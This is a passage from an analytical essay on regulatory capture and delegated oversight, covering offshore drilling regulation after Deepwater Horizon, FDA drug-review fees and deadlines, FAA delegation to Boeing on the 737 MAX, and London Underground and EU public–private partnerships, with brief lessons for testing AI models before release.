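Congress had done little to correct this. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, legislators supported offshore drilling in several ways between the 1989 Exxon Valdez tanker spill and 2010, but introduced no legislation on the risks of drilling in deep water. No committee in either chamber was responsible for overseeing offshore safety separately from development and royalties. Federal law also capped most companies' liability for damages at $75 million per spill, unless they had been grossly negligent or broken safety rules, while BP's damages ran to tens of billions of dollars. The cap gave companies little financial reason to spend more on safety.

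A month after the explosion, before the commission had reported, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would split up MMS because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions" (*Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster*, The Regulatory Review, 2011). By 2011 the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management was handling leases, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement was inspecting rigs, and the Office of Natural Resources Revenue was collecting the money.

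### Carrigan's challenge to the usual explanation

Christopher Carrigan, a public policy scholar at George Washington University, doubts that Salazar's diagnosis explains much. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017) combines a statistical comparison of federal agencies with a case study of MMS and a theoretical model. He argues that giving a regulator a second, competing mission can sometimes be better than splitting the work between agencies, because related tasks need coordination. In his account, MMS favoured development mainly because Congress and the public wanted more domestic oil, and a separate regulator would have faced the same pressure.

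The record supports him on royalties. MMS kept royalty collection and offshore operations in different divisions, and the staff who sold oil in Colorado did not approve wells in the Gulf. Their misconduct also cost the government money, as described above. Inspectors behaved improperly too, but again for reasons unrelated to revenue. Employees at the agency's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, accepted sports tickets, lunches and other gifts from oil and gas producers between 2000 and 2008, according to *DOI* (Snow, 2010). A bureau that only inspected rigs could have had the same problem.

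There is also good evidence of political pressure. *Why Agencies Fail*, a Middlebury College blog post, used an interview with the former head of the MMS Gulf office to argue that the agency did what the region's members of Congress expected when it sped up BP's permit. The commission's description of an inattentive Congress is consistent with this. So is its finding that the rules relied on industry standards, since reorganising the agency would not have given the government better engineers or better standards of its own.

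Carrigan's argument is weaker on leasing. The division that oversaw drilling safety also leased the tracts and approved the drilling plans, so the same managers had to meet the demand for new wells and decide whether each well was safe. Approving the walrus plan is the kind of error one would expect if they valued speed over scrutiny. Inexperience or a shortage of staff could also explain it, and there is no way to test whether a separate safety agency would have avoided it.

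The political pressure that Carrigan emphasises was also connected to the money. Congress could expect billions of dollars a year from offshore leases, and the commission noted that congressional committees considered safety together with "the conflicting goal of resource development and royalties". If the demand for drilling came partly from the demand for revenue, the government had an institutional conflict of interest after all, but at a level above MMS. Separating the agency's tasks would then protect inspectors from their immediate managers, but those managers' superiors would still be under pressure. Legal independence also had only a partial effect on Europe's telephone regulators.

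Blowouts on this scale are so rare that the years since the split provide little evidence of whether it worked. In April 2026 the Interior Department announced that it would recombine the leasing and safety bureaus into a Marine Minerals Administration, and it finalized the merger in July. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum promised a "streamlined approach" that would keep existing protections, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026). The offshore industry's trade association said that having two agencies administer the same law had caused inconsistencies and delays, which is close to Carrigan's point about coordination. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, expected the merger to fast-track risky projects.

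The merger leaves revenue collection in its own office (Mondaq, *Coming Full Circle*, 2026). It therefore keeps the separation that the evidence supports least and ends the one that probably mattered more. It also comes as demand for leases is rising, because a recent law requires 30 lease sales in the Gulf and six in Alaska (Schuler, *Trump Administration Moves to Reunify Offshore Regulators Split After Deepwater Horizon Disaster*, 2026). In August, the new agency's acting director, Matt Giacona, was preparing to leave for Halliburton (Patteson, *Trump's head of offshore leasing leaving for Halliburton*, 2026). Halliburton, an oilfield services company, had supplied the cement for the BP well that blew out.

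### Who pays for drug reviews

The Deepwater Horizon commission recommended that drilling companies pay regular fees to fund the agencies that regulate them, so that safety oversight would no longer depend on what Congress chose to spend. By then, the FDA had worked under a similar system for almost two decades.

Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act in 1992, when new drug applications faced long backlogs and companies could not predict review times. The law let the FDA charge companies fees in return for meeting performance goals, according to the American Action Forum, a policy research group. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Either the extra reviewers paid for by the fees or the new deadlines could have caused the drop.

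A company now pays the FDA one fee when it applies and another every year for each approved prescription drug. In fiscal 2025, an application with clinical data cost about $4.3 million, and the annual fee was about $404,000 per product. Only the annual fee, which supplies about 80% of the total, depends on approval. Still, one more approval adds little to the FDA's income, because the law fixes the total for each year first and then divides it among the products on the market. An additional drug mostly lowers the fee for the others.

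The FDA still depends heavily on industry fees, which by its own budget summaries paid for roughly two-thirds of its work on human drugs, including generics, in the early 2020s. To keep fees from replacing public money, Congress lets the FDA spend them only if public funding stays above certain minimums. Tight budgets can make those minimums hard to meet. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers* reported that under a House bill for fiscal 2026, the agency might have to cut work that fees do not support in order to spend enough public money on drug review.

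### Negotiating the goals with industry

The law that authorises drug fees expires every five years. Before each renewal, FDA officials and industry representatives negotiate a "commitment letter" that sets out the agency's goals and what the fees will pay for. The current law runs out in September 2027, and the two sides spent late 2025 and the first half of 2026 agreeing on terms for 2028 to 2032.

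Industry does more in these talks than comment on a draft. Minutes published by the FDA show that industry representatives reviewed the draft finance section of the letter and asked for a more detailed breakdown of the agency's spending, while FDA staff drafted the wording of the law. *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that in February 2026 companies questioned why spending on salaries had risen in a year when the agency had cut staff. Companies that pay the agency's fees can reasonably ask this, but it means that a regulator has to justify its payroll to the companies it regulates.

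Patient and consumer groups had less influence. They met FDA officials separately, and in April 2026 heard an overview of an agreement that the negotiators had already proposed. The FDA's (2026) summary of the meeting lists their concerns about public health outcomes, transparency and access to data for independent researchers. In May the agency told them that the negotiations had ended. The public can comment on the published letter until 16 October 2026, and Congress must then pass a new law. Elected officials therefore make the final decision, but they will be working from a text that the FDA and the industry wrote, and rejecting it would leave the agency with a large budget shortfall.

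Whether this is capture depends on what effect the goals have. Companies want quick decisions, and so do patients waiting for a drug that works. But a promise of speed is easy to write into a letter and check, and nobody can check in the same way whether a reviewer has thought hard enough.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Under the goals that Congress revised in 1997, the FDA aims to decide 90% of standard applications within 10 months and 90% of priority applications within six. Although a rejection would also meet the deadline, a reviewer who still has doubts about a promising drug may feel pressed to approve it when more time would have settled them.

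Daniel Carpenter, the capture scholar, tested this with the physician Jerry Avorn and a medical student, Evan James Zucker. They gathered approval times for every new molecular entity (a drug with an active ingredient the FDA had not approved before) reviewed between 1950 and 2004. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they checked whether the timing of approvals changed after the law introduced deadlines. Approvals began to cluster just before the deadlines, and the researchers then compared the later safety records of drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those of other drugs.

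Drugs approved in the two-month window were four to five times as likely to leave the market or need serious safety warnings later, according to Relias Media's *News Briefs*. They included the painkiller Vioxx, which its maker withdrew in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Outsourcing-Pharma's *FDA deadlines compromise drug safety* (2008) quotes Carpenter as saying that withdrawals alone were two to three times as likely. The published paper reported an odds ratio of 5.5 for safety withdrawals, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the estimate is imprecise, and the data are consistent with either a small or a very large increase in risk.

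Drugs approved just before their deadlines had worse safety records than drugs that missed them. If the only explanation were that difficult drugs take longer to review and cause more trouble on any schedule, the drugs that missed their deadlines should have had the worst records of all. The comparison makes the deadline itself a more likely cause, although the FDA did not assign drugs to review times at random, and those that missed the deadline may have differed in other ways.

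Later in 2008, FDA staff members Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple challenged the study in the same journal, arguing that errors in the dataset had affected the results. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn revised their data and replied that drugs approved just before the deadline still had more safety problems. There were so few withdrawals that moving a handful of drugs from one group to the other could change the estimate substantially, so the exact multiples deserve little weight. The general pattern has held up better. In 2012 Carpenter and three other co-authors published an analysis in the *American Journal of Political Science* that again linked approvals just before the deadline to more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts.

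Carpenter and his co-authors blamed the deadlines, and none of this shows that the fees themselves made reviewers lenient. According to Psychiatric Times, they argued that relying "more on staffing and less on deadlines" would keep reviews as efficient without the added risk. Since fees pay for much of the staff, this remedy could require higher fees.

### What faster approval was worth

Delaying an effective drug also harms patients, though nobody can name those who would have lived if it had come a year earlier. A few dangerous drugs therefore do not show that faster review was a mistake. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues tried to measure both the harm and the benefit of faster review in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005). They estimated how much sooner drugs reached the market because of the fee law, valued the resulting sales and converted the gains to patients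 and companies into years of life.

By this method, faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years. The estimate of harm was based on drugs that companies submitted under the first two versions of the law and later withdrew for safety reasons, and its extreme upper bound was about 56,000 life-years lost. Even the lowest estimate of the benefit was more than three times that upper bound.

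The estimate depends on how well sales measure health. Vioxx's revenue, for example, counts as a benefit until evidence of harm appears. The life-years are converted from economic value, which includes company profits, rather than counted from patients who survived. The calculation covers withdrawn drugs but omits harm from drugs that stayed on sale with stronger warnings, which Carpenter and his co-authors also found to be more common after late approvals.

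The two studies can both be right, because they answer different questions. Philipson and colleagues compared the fee system with the slower reviews that preceded it. Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs within that system, and their results suggest that it could keep most of its speed and reduce some of its risk if reviewers had more flexibility near the deadline. The proposed letter for 2028 to 2032 would add slightly more flexibility. It would let the FDA extend the goal date once at its own discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). How much this helps will depend on whether reviewers can use the extension without having to defend it in the next round of negotiations.

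### Royalties, fees and deadlines compared

Royalties create much the same incentive as a shareholding. The government receives a bonus and a share of the oil only if it leases a tract, which gives it a financial reason to lease. A drug review fee that a company owes regardless of the decision creates no such incentive, because the agency's income is the same whether it approves or rejects the drug. The agency still depends on the industry's goodwill when the fee law comes up for renewal. That pressure is weaker in any single case, but it applies to the agency's work as a whole.

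A deadline can lead an agency to decide with less information. To take invented numbers, suppose a reviewer believes there is a 5% chance that a drug has a hidden defect that would do $2 billion of harm, and that three more months of analysis would detect such a defect half the time. The extra analysis is then worth 5% × 50% × $2 billion, or $50 million. If the delay would do $40 million of harm to patients, the reviewer should wait. Now suppose that missing the deadline would also give the agency a bad performance report before its next negotiation, which it would value avoiding at $15 million. The total downside of waiting is now $55 million, so the reviewer approves the drug. This would happen even if nobody favoured the company, and even if taxpayers paid for the review.

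A government could therefore charge AI developers for testing without giving its testers a reason to pass a model, provided that the developer owes the fee whatever the result and cannot choose a more lenient tester. The timetable would need separate protection, because the deadline for pre-deployment evaluation is usually the developer's own launch date. The FDA can miss its target date for a review and keep the drug off the market until it finishes, but a testing body that cannot delay a release has to report whatever it has found by the launch date.

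## Boeing employees doing the aviation regulator's work

Drug companies' fees pay many of the FDA's reviewers, who still work for the government, but in aviation the manufacturer's own employees do much of the reviewing. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve US-built aircraft before they can carry passengers, authorises these employees to act on its behalf. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX through this process in March 2017. Two of the planes later crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

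The most detailed public account of the approval is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. It partly blames regulatory capture, but much of its evidence also fits simpler explanations, such as the agency having too few engineers and Boeing withholding what it knew.

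### Who the authorised staff work for

The FAA has delegated some of its work for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same. Under the older system, the FAA appointed individual engineers, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which took full effect in 2009. Under an ODA, the FAA authorises a company instead of individual engineers, and experienced companies choose the people who will act for the government.

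Boeing employed about 1,500 of these authorised representatives. It paid and supervised them, and could dismiss them. The FAA could withdraw their delegated authority but had no say over their salaries or promotions. Boeing managers and advisers also stood between the representatives and the FAA's engineers, partly to reduce the number of questions that reached the agency. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that the FAA commissioned after the crashes, concluded that these layers prevented the "free communication of issues/concerns to the FAA".

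The FAA issues a type certificate for a design, a production certificate for a factory that can build the design reliably, and an airworthiness certificate for each finished plane. For a new design, the authorised staff examine tests and documents and decide whether each part meets the rules. The FAA then reviews their work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, and issues the type certificate itself. It is supposed to delegate only familiar or low-risk items and to assess anything new or critical to safety itself.

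A regulator can delegate more of its work as a project proceeds. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing, or about a third. By November 2016, four months before approval, Boeing had 79 of 91, or 87%. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. Boeing had more than 60 authorised representatives for each FAA engineer. The engineers did not have to check every representative's work, but they covered five aircraft families, with two technical staff assigned to each.

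### How the FAA lost sight of the flight-control software

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different position on the wing, which made the plane less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. On both fatal flights, a faulty reading from that sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly until the pilots could not recover.

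According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing had evidence of the danger in November 2012. A company test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew of it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing said no rule required it to share the documents.

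In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. According to the minutes of their meeting, presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative, whose job was to represent the FAA, accepted this description, which would attract less of the FAA's attention.

Another representative asked in 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. Boeing kept the single-sensor design. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a change that gave MCAS more power to move the plane's horizontal stabiliser at low speed, and Boeing did not redo its analysis of possible failures after the change. Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to remove references to MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the more powerful version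 until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

That June, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, an authorised representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, both of which were later central to the crashes. Boeing's test pilots discounted these concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA.

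The FAA originally kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that FAA specialists with full knowledge of the system would probably have seen that it could overpower the plane's other controls.

The failure to report continued after approval. In August 2017 Boeing realised that a warning meant to alert pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most of the planes. An authorised representative agreed to delay the repair until 2020 and did not tell the FAA.

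The Transportation Department's inspector general (DOT OIG) audited the approval in 2021. According to the aviation news site AVweb, the auditors found that Boeing and the FAA had followed established processes, but that gaps in the FAA's guidance on new technology in existing models led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The House committee also acknowledged that in some cases the representatives broke no rule by staying silent. The FAA could therefore have enforced all its rules and still not learned about the simulator test.

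### Pressure on both sides

In November 2016, at the height of work on the approval, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. The survey did not measure how often pressure changed a decision. Some of the representatives objected to MCAS inside the company but did not tell the FAA. The 2021 audit found that Boeing's system did "not ensure ODA personnel are adequately independent", as quoted in Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*.

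The FAA's own employees felt pressure too. In a survey that the research organisation MITRE ran for the agency in 2019 and 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service said external pressure got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the 7,147 people in the wider safety organisation responded, so those with complaints may be overrepresented. But the House committee also documented cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with Boeing, on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for the 787 Dreamliner. Those managers were government employees, so replacing Boeing's representatives with civil servants would not have removed the company's influence.

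### The FAA's defence of delegation

In March 2019 the FAA's acting administrator, Dan Elwell, told a Senate hearing that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the delegated work itself. That is $180,000 per person, a plausible annual cost for skilled staff. This expense is a strong argument against abolishing delegation, but a much weaker one against reducing it. At the same cost per person, replacing all 1,500 of Boeing's representatives would cost $270 million. Adding 50 engineers to the FAA's Boeing office would roughly triple the number there and cost $9 million.

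The best reason for delegation is that Boeing's engineers know their own aircraft, and even a much larger budget would not immediately give the FAA that knowledge. An FAA engineer who has never worked on a flight-control system may learn less from a month of reading than a Boeing engineer could explain in an afternoon.

The agency's other defence is aviation's safety record. Two months before the first MAX crash, the FAA reported that US commercial aviation deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death. The FAA delegated work throughout this period, so delegation is compatible with very safe flying.

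But the record is weaker evidence about the ODA system, because most planes in service during those years had designs that the FAA approved before the system existed. The two 737 MAX planes that crashed also belonged to foreign airlines, so the 346 deaths do not count in the US figures even though the FAA had approved the design. Boeing developed both the 737 MAX and the 787 under the ODA system, and regulators grounded both. The 787 had battery fires, which US accident investigators attributed to a flaw in Boeing's design and to the FAA's failure to notice it. Two models are too few to show that the new system is worse than the old one, but they weaken an argument that depends on the record of earlier planes.

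### What delegation caused

Some of what went wrong would probably have happened without delegation. In January 2021, to settle a criminal charge, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided how much training MAX pilots needed. A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022. The FAA had not delegated that decision, but its staff relied on what Boeing told them. Government engineers reviewing MCAS from Boeing's documents would have had to do the same.

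The commercial pressure would also have existed under any system. Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus model and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving from the previous 737. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Calling MCAS a new function would have made simulator training more likely.

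The FAA's lack of expertise is harder to separate from delegation. The officials who approved the change to the manual did not know about the redesign, partly because of poor communication between the agency's offices, an ordinary administrative failure. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review suggested that FAA engineers may have lacked the insight to assess the MAX because they had been so little involved in the work. Engineers have fewer chances to learn when their agency delegates most of its reviews. In 2015 the inspector general had already found that the FAA's oversight of authorised companies often turned up minor problems, such as paperwork errors, rather than safety risks.

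Delegation had its clearest effect on the representatives who knew about the problem. At least four authorised representatives had seen the simulator result, and another had recognised the danger of repeated activation. An FAA engineer in a government office would probably not have been in those meetings. Delegation therefore put the government's representatives where they could see the problem, but their employer would lose money if the agency heard about it, and they had no duty to report it.

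The 2013 meeting fits Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture reasonably well, because Boeing's staff deliberately tried to reduce scrutiny of one system. The evidence of capture in the wider ODA programme is mixed. Industry clearly helped to shape the programme, since the FAA expanded delegation on the advice of a committee co-chaired by people from the agency and Boeing. But a 2012 law had required the FAA to work with industry on its certification process, and the agency was short of staff.

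### The 2020 law and the door plug

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve new authorised representatives, and supervisors may not interfere with their work. The law also restricts the FAA's delegation of critical design features until the agency has checked the assumptions about how pilots will respond. Under these rules, Boeing could not lawfully have withheld the 2012 simulator result from the FAA while asking it to accept a four-second response.

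The law also created a panel of experts to examine how manufacturers used their delegated powers. By the time it reported in February 2024, Boeing had reorganised how it managed its authorised staff. The panel considered the new structure better but found that it still made retaliation possible, particularly through salaries and the rankings that determine who is furloughed first, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024). Koenig (2024) reports that employees responsible for checking Boeing's planes still questioned whether they could raise concerns without retaliation. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA agreed with them all, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024).

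Seven weeks before the panel reported, a door plug (a panel that fills an unused emergency exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody was seriously hurt. The National Transportation Safety Board later found that workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug for a repair, closed it without the four bolts that hold it in place, and kept no record of the work.

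The FAA itself had certified the plane, so the accident was not another failure of delegation. In 2019 the agency had taken back the job of issuing final airworthiness certificates for every new 737 MAX. Its inspectors saw the plane at the end of production, when the cabin wall covered the place where the bolts should have been. A check at that stage could not make up for poor records and weak supervision earlier in the factory.

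In *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), the Department of Transportation's inspector general examined the FAA's earlier supervision of Boeing's production and judged the agency's processes "not effective". The audit made 16 recommendations, according to Flying's *DOT Audit*.

### What Boeing may certify again

The FAA had also taken back the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for the 787 in 2022, because of production defects. It tried to return some of this work to Boeing in August 2023. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, a post on a travel blog, reports that the inspector general found no objective criteria behind the attempt, and that for the 787 it was based on only three inspections. The door-plug accident then halted the plan.

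The 2024 audit recommended that the FAA set "specific and measurable criteria" for Boeing to meet before it regained any delegated work. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, the FAA agreed to do this by 30 September 2025. The day before that deadline, it began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 planes. Boeing and the FAA issued certificates in alternate weeks, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Gets Limited Delegation for 737 MAX and 787 Airworthiness Certificates*. In July 2026 the FAA stopped alternating and let Boeing certify all new planes of both types. FAA (2026) says the agency had seen "comparable production quality findings" over eight months, whichever side issued the certificates.

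Alternating the certifier is a sensible way to detect leniency, and it resembles the rotation of bank examiners that exposed lenient state supervisors. The result would be more persuasive if the FAA's announcement had included figures. Boeing's staff also knew that the agency would base its decision on a comparison of the two sets of findings, so they had a strong reason to be careful during the trial. And comparing findings cannot reveal defects that both sides miss, as the FAA's own inspectors had missed the bolts.

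There is still a good case for the decision. The FAA argued in 2025 that delegation would free its inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly and look for trends in defects. The door-plug workers made their mistake during assembly, so an inspector there might do more good than one signing certificates at the end. The benefit depends on the FAA moving its inspectors to the factory and keeping them there when budgets tighten. Boeing's new power is also limited to finished planes, so the company cannot approve the designs of the MAX 7 and MAX 10 versions of the aircraft on its own.

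### Conditions for borrowing a company's staff

Authorised staff need to be able to report directly to the regulator without their managers punishing them for it. The 2020 law prohibits interference, but it is difficult to prove that a low salary rise was retaliation. A stronger safeguard would be to stop managers who are responsible for production schedules from deciding these employees' pay and layoff rankings. The Gujarat experiment went further by paying pollution auditors from a central fund. That would be harder at Boeing, where authorised staff may want to spend the rest of their careers, but it would suit outside evaluators placed inside AI companies. A duty to report matters as much as protection, because the representatives who knew about the simulator test could stay silent without breaking a rule.

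The regulator also needs enough expertise to decide for itself what is new or dangerous. Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, and the FAA accepted this. A rule that reserves unusual items for the agency offers little protection if the company decides which items are routine. To retain its expertise, the agency probably also needs to do some routine reviews itself, so that its engineers stay in practice. Unions representing FAA staff warned in February 2017, a month before the MAX's approval, that later audits were unlikely to catch an unsafe design that nobody outside the company had reviewed at the time.

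Finally, the agency must be able to take work back, which requires inspectors who can step in as well as the legal power the FAA always had. The FAA certified finished 737 MAX planes itself for almost six years, so it could recover a narrow task, but taking back most of the design work would have been far harder. Fines are a poor substitute. In 2015 Boeing settled a series of enforcement cases for $12 million, with up to $24 million more due if it broke the agreement, while its gross profit in 2018 alone was nearly $20 billion. By mid-2019 Boeing had reportedly missed some of its commitments, and the FAA had not demanded the extra money. Withdrawing approval powers can cost the company more than a fine by slowing deliveries, but the agency has to accept the delay and the complaints that follow.

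## Audits of public–private partnerships in London and the European Union

The FAA relied on Boeing for engineers, whereas a government that enters a public–private partnership (PPP) relies on a company to raise money and stay solvent. The contract is supposed to protect taxpayers by making the company pay when work runs late or over budget. But if the company maintains something that cannot stop, such as an underground railway, the government has to step in when the company fails, and may also have to repay the company's lenders. The government therefore has a financial reason to keep the company in business.

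### How a contract moves risk to a company

When a government buys a road, it normally pays the builder during construction and arranges maintenance separately. Under the most common type of public–private partnership (PPP), one company designs, builds, finances, maintains and operates the road, and recovers its money over 20 to 30 years. Some contracts pay the company for keeping the road open and in good condition, so it loses money if it maintains the road poorly. Others pay it according to traffic, so it loses money if too few people drive. The European Court of Auditors explains in *Public Private Partnerships in the EU* (2018) that each risk should go to whichever side can manage it best. For example, the company usually takes on construction costs, while the government keeps political risks.

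A company can absorb losses only up to the amount its investors have at stake. The two Metronet companies, which won most of the upgrade work on the London Underground, had access to £350 million from shareholders and £2.65 billion in loans, and the public sector guaranteed 95% of the loans. Shareholders and lenders could therefore lose at most about £480 million, while planned spending in the first seven and a half years was £8.7 billion. The state would have to cover any further losses to keep the trains running.

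### Metronet's owners and lenders

The British government chose PPPs because London Underground had a poor record on large projects. London Underground continued to run the trains, while two consortia took on the modernisation work under 30-year contracts. Metronet was responsible for about two-thirds of the work from April 2003, and Tube Lines for the rest.

Balfour Beatty, Bombardier, WS Atkins, EDF and Thames Water owned Metronet and were also its main suppliers, because Metronet guaranteed them its contracts for capital works. The National Audit Office's *The failure of Metronet* (2009) named poor governance and leadership as the main cause of the collapse. Many decisions required all five owners to agree, and an owner that earned money from a supply contract had less reason to fix problems with it. The suppliers also had better information about costs than Metronet's managers did. By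 March 2006, London Underground had accepted only 11 of the 35 refurbished stations due by then. In a later sample of 31 stations, Metronet expected to spend 2.2 times its budget on average.

The Department for Transport counted on Metronet's lenders to watch the company closely, but the guarantee left them with only £31 million of their £627 million in loans at risk. They earned an estimated £30 million in fees and interest margins, before costs. The lenders monitored how fast Metronet spent money but did not compare this closely with the work delivered. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee later called the department's reliance on them "extremely naive", according to Local Government Lawyer. Before the contracts were final, the MP Austin Mitchell asked why the government had given the guarantee (Hansard, 2002). A minister replied that negotiating the contracts was a matter for London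 Underground.

### The review that Metronet skipped

Each Metronet company had to cover the first £50 million of efficient but unforeseen costs in each seven-and-a-half-year period. The public sector would pay any efficient costs above that, while Metronet was supposed to pay for its own inefficiency. An independent official, the PPP Arbiter, decided which costs were efficient. He could demand information but could rule on who should pay only when a party asked him to.

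In 2005 the Arbiter was due to report on Metronet's performance. That March, London Underground and the lenders let Metronet skip the report, despite evidence that it was underperforming. London Underground feared that the Arbiter, working from poor data, might find some of the extra costs efficient and leave the public sector to pay them. It also wanted Metronet to concentrate on improving its work. The parties agreed on a confidential practice run instead. In October 2005 Metronet told the Arbiter that its two companies would overspend by £27 million and £35 million, both below the £50 million threshold. Four months later it raised the projected total to £1.2 billion.

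The National Audit Office thought a 2005 report would have made Metronet's problems public and could have led to greater efforts to limit the cost to taxpayers. Metronet then delayed asking for a full review until June 2007, hoping for a settlement. It wanted an extra £551 million for one of its two companies over the next year. On 16 July the Arbiter provisionally allowed £121 million, and two days later both companies entered administration, a form of insolvency.

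Members of Parliament later criticised the limits on the Arbiter's powers, and Parliament's Transport Committee recommended in 2008 that he report every year whether or not he was asked. The department gave about £1 billion a year towards the contracts but was not a party to them and could not attach conditions to the money. The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee (2010) still judged the department's oversight inadequate in its report on Metronet's failure, because the National Audit Office had warned the department in 2004 against a "hands-off" approach.

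### What the collapse cost

The service continued after Metronet failed. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, made £900 million in loans available to the administrators, who were running a deficit of about £13 million a week, according to the Transport Committee's *Select Committee on Transport Second Report*. In February 2008 the public sector bought 95% of Metronet's debt for about £1.75 billion, almost all of it funded by a grant from the Department for Transport.

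Taxpayers received track, stations and other work for most of that payment, so only part of it was a loss. To estimate the loss, the National Audit Office added up everything the public sector had spent, between £5.04 billion and £5.10 billion in 2007 prices. It then subtracted what an efficient company financed by debt would have needed for the same work, between £4.69 billion and £4.87 billion. The difference is between £170 million and £410 million. The range is wide partly because the Arbiter had studied the efficiency of only one Metronet company, and the auditors assumed the other was equally inefficient. They did not consider whether the public sector could have done the work more cheaply itself.

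The PPP did transfer some risk. The National Audit Office estimated that private shareholders and lenders lost £452 million, not counting any profit the owners had made as suppliers. The Transport Committee still considered losses of £70 million for each parent company "relatively modest" and described Metronet as a "buffer-zone" between those companies and their obligations.

The committee thought the PPP model itself was flawed, but the department blamed Metronet alone, according to Property Week. The example of Tube Lines partly supports the department's view, since the company worked under a similar contract but put its major contracts out to tender and had to absorb the first £200 million of extra costs. But Tube Lines is a single comparison, and Transport for London bought it out as well in 2010.

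### Twelve European projects

The European Court of Auditors examined 12 PPPs in France, Greece, Ireland and Spain, six of them roads and six broadband or other digital networks. They came from a list of 84 projects that had received EU money between 2000 and 2014. Seven of the nine completed projects finished late, with delays ranging from two months to more than four years. Five motorways in Greece and Spain needed almost €1.5 billion in extra public money, of which the EU paid about 30%. The auditors judged that the governments had spent this money ineffectively because it did not bring the benefits PPPs are supposed to offer.

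Most of it, nearly €1.2 billion, went to three Greek motorways. Greece had made the companies bear most of the risk of low traffic. After the financial crisis, traffic fell about 50% below the most pessimistic forecasts, and the banks stopped lending, which halted construction. Because the contracts protected the companies in exceptional circumstances, Greece could either abandon the roads and face lawsuits and possible compensation claims, or pay to restart construction. It chose to pay, and cut the length of two of the roads by about half. The cost per kilometre of the Olympia motorway rose by 69%.

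The traffic collapse explains only part of the extra money. About €470 million filled gaps caused mainly by lower toll revenue and higher financing costs. The other €705 million went mainly on speeding up work and on delays the government was responsible for, such as late environmental permits and land purchases. Greece signed the contracts before settling these matters, so better preparation could have avoided part of the bill even in a crisis.

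In Spain, the company that upgraded the A-1 motorway formally bore the risks of both low traffic and poor maintenance. Traffic was 35% below forecast, which made the road easier to maintain. The state paid the company bonuses for the road's excellent condition, and these offset the company's losses from the low traffic.

### Why governments chose PPPs

Careful buyers compare a PPP with ordinary procurement before they choose. The authorities made no comparison for the Greek and Spanish motorways, which were five of the 12 projects. Three other projects did not legally need one because they involved no direct public payments. Ireland refused to give the auditors its comparison for the N17/N18 motorway. France made comparisons for the remaining three, but with unreliable cost data and overly optimistic revenue forecasts.

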